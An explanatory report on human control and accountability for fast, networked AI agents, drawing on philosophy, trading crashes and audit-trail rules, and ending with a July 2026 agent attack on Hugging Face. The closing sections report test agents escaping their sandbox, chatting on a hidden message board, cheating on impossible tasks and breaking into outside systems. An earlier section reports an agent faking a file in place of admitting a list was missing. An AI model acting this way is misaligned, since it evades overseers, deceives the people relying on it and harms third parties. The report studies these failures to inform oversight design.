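# Keeping control of fast, networked AI systems and tracing who is responsible for what they do

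## Control, responsibility and why speed and connections weaken both

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats, without a person approving every step. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers, process claims and negotiate purchases. Many agents work faster than anyone can check them, which leaves people little chance to stop a mistake before it takes effect. Some also pass work to agents run by other organisations, and a long chain of agents makes it hard to establish afterwards which of them made the mistake, on whose authority it acted and who is responsible for the damage.

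Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a limit of $20,000 to buy server hardware. The agent negotiates through a broker's agent, which deals in turn with a supplier's agent. During the talks, which take several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the purchasing agent read the limit only on the first day, and it closes the deal at $16,000. The supplier ships the hardware. The buyer's log contains a confirmed order. The broker's contains an instruction labelled "authorised" and a forwarded order, and the supplier's contains a valid order from a broker in good standing. All three logs are accurate, but none of them covers what happened between the companies.

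*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study written at Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, for the Australian government, describes a version of this scenario with only a buyer and a seller. It also points out that a field with a name like "authorised" can mean different things in practice to each side of a deal, so two agents may exchange a perfectly formed message and act on different readings of it. An opinion article in the Observer in August 2026 imagines the same problem in medicine, where one agent helps with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription and a third dispenses the drug. In this example, the wrong drug arrives and each party can show a record that clears it, but nobody recorded the handoff. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes a similar weakness inside single software systems, where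 monitoring can catch the failure of a component but miss a failure at the boundary between two.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the story, the buying company, the broker and the supplier are all principals, each with its own agent. A provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. The buying company deployed its purchasing agent and may well have bought it from a provider that took no part in the order. The three agents form a multi-agent system, which is any set of two or more agents whose outputs affect one another, under one organisation or several. When a principal authorises an agent, which authorises another, and so on, the sequence is a delegation chain.

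An execution log is the time-ordered record of an agent's actions, messages, tool calls and approvals. The log is tamper-evident if a later reader can detect that someone altered or deleted an entry. Traceability means that people can follow an outcome back through recorded actions to the agents and people behind it. There can be very little traceability between three companies even if each keeps a good execution log.

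### What control requires

A person controls an outcome if they know enough to see that it needs changing and have the authority, means and time to change it. The manager in the story knew about the error and had the authority and days in which to correct it. She lacked the means, because entering a new figure in the permission system had no effect on an agent that had already read the old one. If the agents had closed the deal in four seconds, she would have lacked the time as well.

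Putting a person somewhere in the process does not ensure meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) makes this point about weapons, the field where the phrase began. An operator may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more, may have too little information to do anything except press a button when a light comes on, or may misjudge what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about what kind of control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. They extend the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

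The first condition, tracking, is that the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The purchasing agent failed this condition because the company had a reason to spend less and the agent did not change its behaviour in response. Tracking does not require a person to approve each action. An agent that checked its limit again before every commitment would have stayed within the company's wishes without supervision, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a highly autonomous system can still be under human control.

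Their second condition, tracing, requires a design that always lets people trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That human must have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system, so traceability alone is not enough. A flawless log would not satisfy the condition if it led to an employee who clicked "approve" four hundred times that day with no idea what the agent could do.

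### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

On the usual view, people are responsible only for what they could control. Matthias applies this to ordinary machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results as long as the machine works as specified. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

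Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery and that nobody could have predicted this behaviour. Matthias adds that a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes make errors, so an error is not necessarily a defect. He calls this a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it.

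He also considers the obvious remedy of having an expert confirm each of the machine's decisions and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. If an expert were available to check every decision, nobody would need the program. The same holds for agents that a company buys because its staff cannot handle the volume of work.

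The argument is weaker where the machine's behaviour was foreseeable. The purchase went wrong because someone built an agent that checked its limit only once, an ordinary mistake that an engineer could have anticipated. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning of the risks. Much of what looks like a responsibility gap may be earlier negligence by people who had plenty of time to prevent the mistake.

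The responsibility gap arises because nobody had enough control, but responsibility can also be hard to assign when several people each had some. In a 1996 paper on accountability in computing, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied an older idea, the problem of many hands, to software. When many people and organisations contribute to a system, each may have done or known too little to seem a fair target for blame. In the purchase, these might be the provider's engineer, the manager who mistyped the limit, the broker who chose the label "authorised" and the supplier who accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say after a failure who or what was responsible.

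A common reply to both worries is that existing law already assigns responsibility for most such harms. This reply is strong on compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court may therefore order a company to pay for its agent's mistake even if no employee deserves punishment. Where nobody is at fault, societies have long spread the cost through insurance and taxation.

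*On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) describes a gap in German contract law. A software agent has no legal capacity to act, so it cannot be liable for a breach, and if the company running it can show that it met its own obligations, the other party bears the loss. Waltermann finds a similar gap in German tort law, the law of civil wrongs. She treats both gaps as fixable, since law is a human construction and legislators may assign responsibility to the people and companies behind an AI system, to the system itself, or to both. But even with the gaps closed, a rule that the party whose agent caused the loss must pay is of little use to a buyer who cannot show whose agent it was.

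### Speed

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* about machines whose actions are so fast and so hard to reverse that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. He argued that people using such a machine had better be very sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they actually want. On this advice, they have to exercise control before the machine starts. In the purchase, the purpose was wrong from the first day because the company typed $20,000 when it meant $10,000.

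Some tasks cannot be slowed down. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car, which must avoid a collision in a split second and cannot consult a human controller first. Most office work has no such deadline, but the number of actions makes it hard to control.

If an agent performs 600 actions an hour and checking one action properly takes a minute, a reviewer who never pauses can check 60 actions an hour, or 10 per cent of what the agent does. With ten such agents the share falls to 1 per cent, and checking every action would take 100 reviewers. In general, one reviewer who makes *c* checks an hour, over *n* agents that each take *a* actions an hour, checks a fraction *c*/(*na*) of their actions.

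These percentages somewhat understate the problem. At 600 actions an hour the agent acts every six seconds, so it takes ten more actions in the minute that a reviewer spends on one. The company could make the agent wait for approval of each action, but that would cut its speed by nine-tenths, to 60 actions an hour. Sampling is also bad at catching harm that shows only when someone sees several actions together. If a reviewer must examine three particular actions to see a fault, and has an independent 10 per cent chance of picking each, the chance of seeing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the chance of picking each is 1 per cent, it falls to one in a million.

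Reviewers need not sample at random. Reid and colleagues suggest that automated rules could handle low-risk, reversible actions, leaving people to examine those that are irreversible, unusual or costly. This would use reviewers' time far better, provided that the rules sort actions correctly. If the rules relied on an out-of-date limit of $20,000, for example, an order for $16,000 would pass as routine.

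Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more actions than their human reviewers can examine. The Observer article gives a rule of thumb, unsupported by measurements, that a person reads the output at five agents and samples it at 30, while at 300 nobody reads everything and the company depends on its log. Saturation can begin long before any visible failure. The one-minute check also assumes an alert reviewer, but people who approve requests all day tend to trust the machine too much and look less closely.

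Once the supplier has shipped the servers, the buyer cannot undo the order alone. It has to ask the supplier, use the marketplace's dispute process or go to court, all of which proceed at human speed. Reid and colleagues therefore list pauses among the available controls, either a stop for human review before a large commitment or a cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final. Both give people more time but reduce the speed for which the deployer chose an agent.

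### Connections

The number of possible connections between agents grows much faster than the number of agents. Each of *n* agents can pair with *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents can form 45 pairs. With 120 times as many agents, or 1,200, there are 719,400 possible pairs, almost 16,000 times as many. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved in the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

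This is an upper limit. Ten agents working in a fixed line, each passing its output to the next, have only nine links. But agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. A shared folder connects every agent that reads from it to every agent that writes to it.

An episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share an online workspace, shows how this happens. Reid and colleagues recount that four agents were organising an event in mid-2025 when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. It asked a second agent to find the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them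 there was nothing to find. The error spread along a path that nobody had designed, and through the folder it reached agents that had never received a message about it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow described the general danger in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. He thought that some serious accidents are to be expected, however careful the staff, in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in sequences that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when one event quickly forces the next, with little slack in which to stop or to substitute something else. Perrow worried that operators of a system with both properties would face a sequence they did not understand and have no time to work it out. A university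 is complex but loosely coupled, so its problems seldom become disasters because people have time to fix them. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact.

Systems of connected agents can be both complex and tightly coupled. Free-form messages and shared files let agents interact in unplanned ways, and machine speed removes the slack between one action and the next. Reid and colleagues sketch a market in which many shopping agents watch the same few energy suppliers. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. The surge in demand leads it to raise its price again, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. Each agent is doing what its user asked. A compulsory delay between decision and transaction would loosen the coupling, and a fixed format for agents' messages would reduce the complexity.

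### Finding the cause and finding the principal

When something goes wrong, an investigator needs to establish which agent, and which of its steps, caused the outcome (causal attribution), and which person or organisation authorised that agent (principal attribution). Establishing one does not establish the other. An investigator may know exactly which agent placed an order but not whom it was acting for. In a deal between three companies, the investigator may be able to identify all three but not determine whose agent made the error.

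Reid and colleagues find that principal attribution fails inside an organisation for ordinary reasons. Several people's agents may share one account, an agent may serve many users without recording whose task it is doing, or the company's identity system may never have connected the agent to a responsible person. They regard all three as control gaps that existing technology can close.

On their account, causal attribution can fail in three ways. First, the records may be incomplete or scattered among several agents and companies, as in the purchase. Second, the records may be complete but the decisive step still hard to identify. In the AI Village, one investigator might choose the first mention of the list. Another might choose the creation of the empty file, because the search might have ended there if the second agent had said that it found nothing. Third, there may be no decisive step,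 because the harm arises from the interaction of many steps. This is called diffuse causation. In the shopping example, prices would swing just as much if any one of the agents were removed.

The authors say that better record-keeping deals with the first two kinds of failure. This is clearly right for missing records. It is less convincing where the record is already complete, because the investigator then needs a way to tell a cause from a mere link in the chain. More logging will not provide one, except perhaps where it captures how each agent interpreted what it received. Where causation is diffuse, the authors accept that an outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. They propose that the principals agree beforehand who will be accountable for each part of a system, so that accountability does not depend on finding a culprit.

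How much an investigator can find out also depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent, so it can give each one an identity, log all of them in the same way and order any of them to stop. If its records are poor, it can improve its record-keeping itself.

In another setting, which includes the server purchase, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, such as the terms of a marketplace. Each organisation can inspect only its own agents, and its logs cover only its own systems. To reconstruct the whole sequence of events, the organisations need identities that all of them can verify and logs that they can combine and trust, but no single organisation can impose these on the others.

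Open networks have no common rules, and nobody has the authority to issue identities to everyone, so an agent can break a promise and return under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The evidence on open networks is thinner, and some of the examples Reid and colleagues give are explicitly hypothetical. When they consulted industry representatives in 2026, they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols, even internally.

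A company can also become part of a multi-agent system without deciding to. It may build a service agent for human customers, test it with them and log every conversation. If a customer then sends her own agent to ask for a refund, two agents are interacting, and the company's log covers only its own side.

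## Automated trading: crashes in minutes and the records regulators then required

Financial markets had to deal with fast automated systems linked in long chains well before AI agents existed. Trading firms have for years let programs decide when to buy and sell, and a customer's order may pass through several firms' systems before it is filled. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and are far simpler than an AI agent, but they act in thousandths of a second and react to one another. Regulators have had to work out how to limit them and trace what they did.

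### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. This account comes from a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length before adding its own analysis.

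Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. It rises when many investors want to buy, but also when a few traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose a program is set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until the volume reaches 20,000, the target rises to 1,800, although nobody new wants to buy.

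High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, were soon passing contracts around among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the joint report's figures for the 14 seconds from 2.45:13. These traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. By then, outstanding orders to buy futures had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

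At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only venue for E-minis, stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place until the exchange reopened the market with an auction. Prices then steadied and by 3.08 were nearly back to their earlier level. Five seconds is a long time for trading programs, though far too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. The pause interrupted a tightly coupled sequence in which each fall in price could set off more sales. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though a single event cannot prove it.

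The pause applied only to the CME's own market. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but according to CME Group, those shares kept falling because orders went to other venues that may not have coordinated with the exchange's rule. More than two minutes after the futures market reopened, shares in the consulting company Accenture traded at one cent. Between 2.40 and 3.00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. Nasdaq announced it would cancel all trades more than 60 per cent off the market price, so some of the damage was reversible.

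The regulators took twelve days to publish preliminary findings on about 36 minutes of trading, and 148 days to publish their full report. The full report came out on 1 October, the same date as *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010).

### What the account records showed

The investigators had unusually good data on futures. The CME had given the CFTC a record of every trade, with the accounts of buyer and seller, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second and a number showing the order of trades within each second. Kirilenko and colleagues used these records for 6 May and the three days before it. E-mini traders have no official labels, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the day without holding much at any time.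 They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

The fast traders accounted for about 34 per cent of trading on the three earlier days, but their combined net holdings never exceeded roughly 4,000 contracts. The Market Makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb much of an order for 75,000 contracts. While prices were falling on 6 May, investors selling to take a lasting position sold 33,944 more contracts than investors buying for the same purpose bought. Most of the difference was bought by traders who could sell the underlying shares at the same time, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

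The study found no significant change in the second-by-second relationship between the fast traders' holdings and prices as the market fell, though the Market Makers' pattern did change. The fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices fell significantly further, but such quick selling was part of their usual pattern. The crash comes close to diffuse causation, since thousands of accounts contributed and most did nothing unusual. It is not a pure case, because the sell program was the largest of the year and the regulators could point to it as the trigger.

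The records did not end the argument about causes. Prices affect what traders do and what traders do affects prices, so the researchers draw no causal conclusions from their main statistical comparison. They also saw only completed trades, not the orders that traders placed and withdrew. Even the big seller's conduct was disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never submitted orders designed to execute at once, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found in a 2016 study that half of its orders were of that kind. Better records can settle a dispute like this, but they are not enough to determine how much of the crash to blame on one large order and how much on the traders who reacted to it.

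### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its own software. Its order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes a sequence of mistakes that began in 2003. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

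In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the router and never checked whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

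When the market opened on 1 August, seven of the eight servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for parent orders it had already filled. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

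Before the market opened at 9.30 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and named the faulty function in the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails began at about 8.01, almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, which made the cause hard to find. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It also sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused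 those servers to run Power Peg as well.

Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the router and 45 minutes to do it. They did not know what was wrong, and Knight had no procedure requiring them to disconnect the router before diagnosing the problem.

### The market access rule

The SEC had already adopted its market access rule for this danger in November 2010, and Knight had been subject to it since July 2011. Customers reach US exchanges through brokers, and some send orders directly through a broker's connection under the broker's identification. The rule makes the broker responsible for controlling the risks of these orders as well as its own orders.

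The broker's systems must check each order against a credit limit for the customer and a capital limit for the firm before sending it to the exchange. Both limits apply to the combined total of orders, so many small orders can breach them. The systems must also block orders that look like mistakes or would break other regulations. With narrow exceptions, the rule puts these checks under the broker's direct and exclusive control so that customers cannot switch them off. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

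Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on what came out of it. The SEC found that the firm could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect in about a second. A practical limit for the whole firm would have been much higher, but even a block at $100 million would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds.

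Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to an SEC (2013) press release. That is less than 3 per cent of what the mistake had already cost it. The rule had failed to make Knight build the required controls, but it made responsibility simple to assign. Every bad order carried the identification of a firm with a legal duty to control it, so the SEC did not have to decide whether the technician who missed a server was more to blame than the engineers who had left old code in place for nine years.

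### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The market access rule applies before a trade, and the Consolidated Audit Trail helps investigators afterwards. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records that preceded the Consolidated Audit Trail. For decades brokers answered the regulator's questions on forms known as blue sheets, which became electronic in the late 1980s. These show completed trades but not the orders that traders changed or withdrew, which investigators need to detect some kinds of market manipulation. Separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options followed. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error because they used different formats and did not always share an identifier for matching records.

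Two years after the 2010 crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, to build one audit trail for shares and options. The system was complete in July 2024.

Suppose Ms Ortiz asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange finds a seller for 600 shares, and Broker B then cancels the remaining 400. In simplified form, the audit trail receives these reports:

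| Reported by | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives order for 1,000 | Customer code, order A-71 |
| Broker A | Sends order to Broker B | Order A-71, route 5 |
| Broker B | Receives order from Broker A | Route 5, order B-19 |
| Broker B | Sends order to exchange | Order B-19, route 8 |
| Exchange | Receives order from Broker B | Route 8, order X-402 |
| Exchange | Trades 600 shares | Order X-402 |
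| Exchange | Cancels 400 shares | Order X-402 |

Each report shares an identifier with the one before it. The company that runs the database joins the reports into what the SEC calls a daisy chain and gives the chain a single number. An investigator who starts from the trade can follow it back to Ms Ortiz's original order. If Broker B left "route 5" out of its report, the chain would break in two. Both halves would be accurate, but neither would show that Broker B was acting for Broker A's customer. The three companies in the server purchase had much the same problem.

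The customer code lets regulators follow one investor's trades across several brokers without knowing who the investor is. To learn Ms Ortiz's name, they must ask a broker separately. The database was originally meant to hold names and other personal details, but the SEC dropped this plan in stages between 2020 and January 2026 over privacy and security concerns.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is too slow to stop a crash in progress. According to *Declawing The CAT* (2025), a summary by the law firm Katten, the linked records are now due by 8 a.m. on the fifth day after a trade, unless a regulator asks for them sooner.

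### The EU's rules on clocks, algorithms and kill functions

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. The European Commission set out its technical details in delegated regulations.

Regulation 2017/574 requires firms that use high-frequency trading to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the international standard time. Two such firms' clocks can therefore differ by up to 200 microseconds, and if two events are closer together than that, nobody can tell from the timestamps alone which came first. The US audit trail allows brokers' clocks to be up to 50 milliseconds out, which is 500 times the EU figure. In the example, Broker B could appear to receive the order before Broker A had sent it. The shared identifiers would still connect the two reports, but an investigator would need accurate clocks to tell which of two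 competing firms reacted first.

Other regulations require firms to record who or what made a decision. Suppose Ms Ortiz lives in the EU and a firm manages her savings. One program decides to buy shares for her, and a second chooses how and where to buy them. The firm's report identifies Ms Ortiz as the client and gives an identification code for each program, listing the first as the source of the investment decision and the second as responsible for execution. If a human trader made either decision, the firm reports that person's identifier instead. Each program's identification code must belong to a particular set of software code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently.

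Where several people decided together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria set beforehand. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, and it resembles the advance agreements that Reid and colleagues propose for AI agents. It produces a name quickly, but how informative that name is depends on the criteria. An algorithm's identifying code also doesn't explain what went wrong inside the algorithm. Such a code on Knight's orders might have led engineers to the router, but they would still have had to find the old function on the eighth server.

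Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the venues they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything. But a kill function cannot undo completed trades, and many of Knight's orders were filled almost at once. The regulation therefore also requires limits before each trade, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds, a period in which Knight made about 7,400 trades on average.

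### The dispute over the Audit Trail

A complete record may be useful to regulators, but it is expensive to keep. When the SEC approved the US audit trail in 2016, it expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the initial 2025 budget was over $248 million. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many.

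The exchanges run the system and often pass the cost on to brokers. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group challenged the SEC's order on who should pay, and a federal appeals court set it aside in July 2025. The SEC approved a revised arrangement in March 2026, and opponents went back to court the same month.

Critics object on privacy grounds to the state holding a record of everyone's trades. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* (2026) reported that some trade groups called this an "Orwellian" threat to investors. Project 2025, a conservative programme for government, proposed abolishing the system. Removing names and addresses answers part of this objection, but a code that follows one person across every broker still reveals a lot once somebody connects it to a name.

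To cut costs, the SEC no longer requires the operators to produce early linked records routinely, and it lets them delete data after three years, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). Until 2025 they had to keep data for six years. These and earlier savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. However, investigators who start late may find that some of the evidence has been deleted.

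On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information, but to the SEC or a company it chooses, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the current arrangements continue in the meantime. The proposal keeps the database because the SEC has no ready substitute. The exchanges that have to run it told the SEC in June that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*).

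### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful idea to borrow from automated trading is a limit enforced outside the agent at the moment it acts. For example, a company can set a spending limit in its payment system, which applies regardless of what the agent has read, misread or forgotten. This works only if every payment goes through that system. A broker knows which connections to guard because an exchange accepts orders only from its members, but an agent with a web browser, an email account and a company card can make commitments on the company's behalf in many more ways.

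An order is also easy to measure. It states what to buy or sell, how much and usually at what price, in a standard format, so a computer can add up a firm's exposure before each trade. Much of what AI agents do has no such figure. A dollar limit will stop an agent from making an extravagant purchase, but not from deleting a customer database or giving a wrong diagnosis. Companies could write rules for these too, but someone would first have to decide which actions are dangerous and how to recognise them in free text.

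Agents could easily pass an identifier along at each handoff, and this would have helped in the server purchase. Getting every company to do it would be difficult. Brokers report the identifiers because the law requires it and they could lose their licences if they refuse. A supplier's agent on an open network may ignore the identifier or invent one. Credentials for AI agents could help show who is behind an agent, but would not oblige it to report anything.

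The EU's algorithm codes would need more detail to identify AI agents. A trading firm knows when it has changed its own program, but the deployer of an AI agent may change its instructions or give it new tools while the provider updates the underlying model. A single code for "the purchasing agent" could cover several quite different systems within a month, so a useful record would also have to give the model version, instructions and tools in use at the time.

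A trading pause is the hardest control to copy for AI agents because they have no single venue. The CME could stop every E-mini trader at once because E-minis traded nowhere else. A large marketplace or payment company could delay everything that passes through it, but agents programmed to complete a task might switch to a competitor that imposed no delay. Orders for Accenture's shares moved to other venues in much the same way and drove the price down to a cent.

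## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: working out what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software, but neither company knew whose agents they were until a week after the attack ended. Investigators of the 2010 crash had a record of every futures trade, but nobody had a complete record of what the agents did, so people at several organisations had to piece the attack together from messages, partial logs and very long transcripts. They used AI models to read most of this material.

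In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve secret data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents in early July, each meant to work alone and without internet access. They got out of the test environment by exploiting flaws in a shared service that supplied their software packages. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

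### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI had warnings before July. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in the package service and noticed that agents had gained forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

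A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were not yet aware of the message board or of how significant the agents' communication was. The two companies then learned of the attack as follows:

| July 2026 | What happened | What staff knew |
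|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI has not yet detected it |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and locks them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It does not know who ran the agents |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is safe |
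| 19 | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI gets an alert but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part | The public learns whose agents they were |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was quite detailed about the attack but wrong about which model was behind it. It described an autonomous system that carried out thousands of small actions through many short-lived computing environments. The company suggested that the system used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. About 95 per cent of the agents actually ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI had deliberately set up with fewer safeguards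 for the test.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating a 19 July alert about an attack on its own infrastructure that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders examined an account at an outside storage company where agents had been leaving files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also come across the same storage account, and the network name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. These matches were strong evidence because the two companies had collected their records separately. But one of the clues had already been in Hugging Face's evidence, and it apparently led nowhere until someone from OpenAI recognised it.

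That same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. In August, OpenAI added that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal says its own platform was not compromised, and OpenAI found no damage to the storage company beyond the use of one customer's account. A company's name in an attack log may therefore mean only that the attackers got into a customer's application or account.

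### Two reconstructions from different evidence

Hugging Face began with a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained many real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

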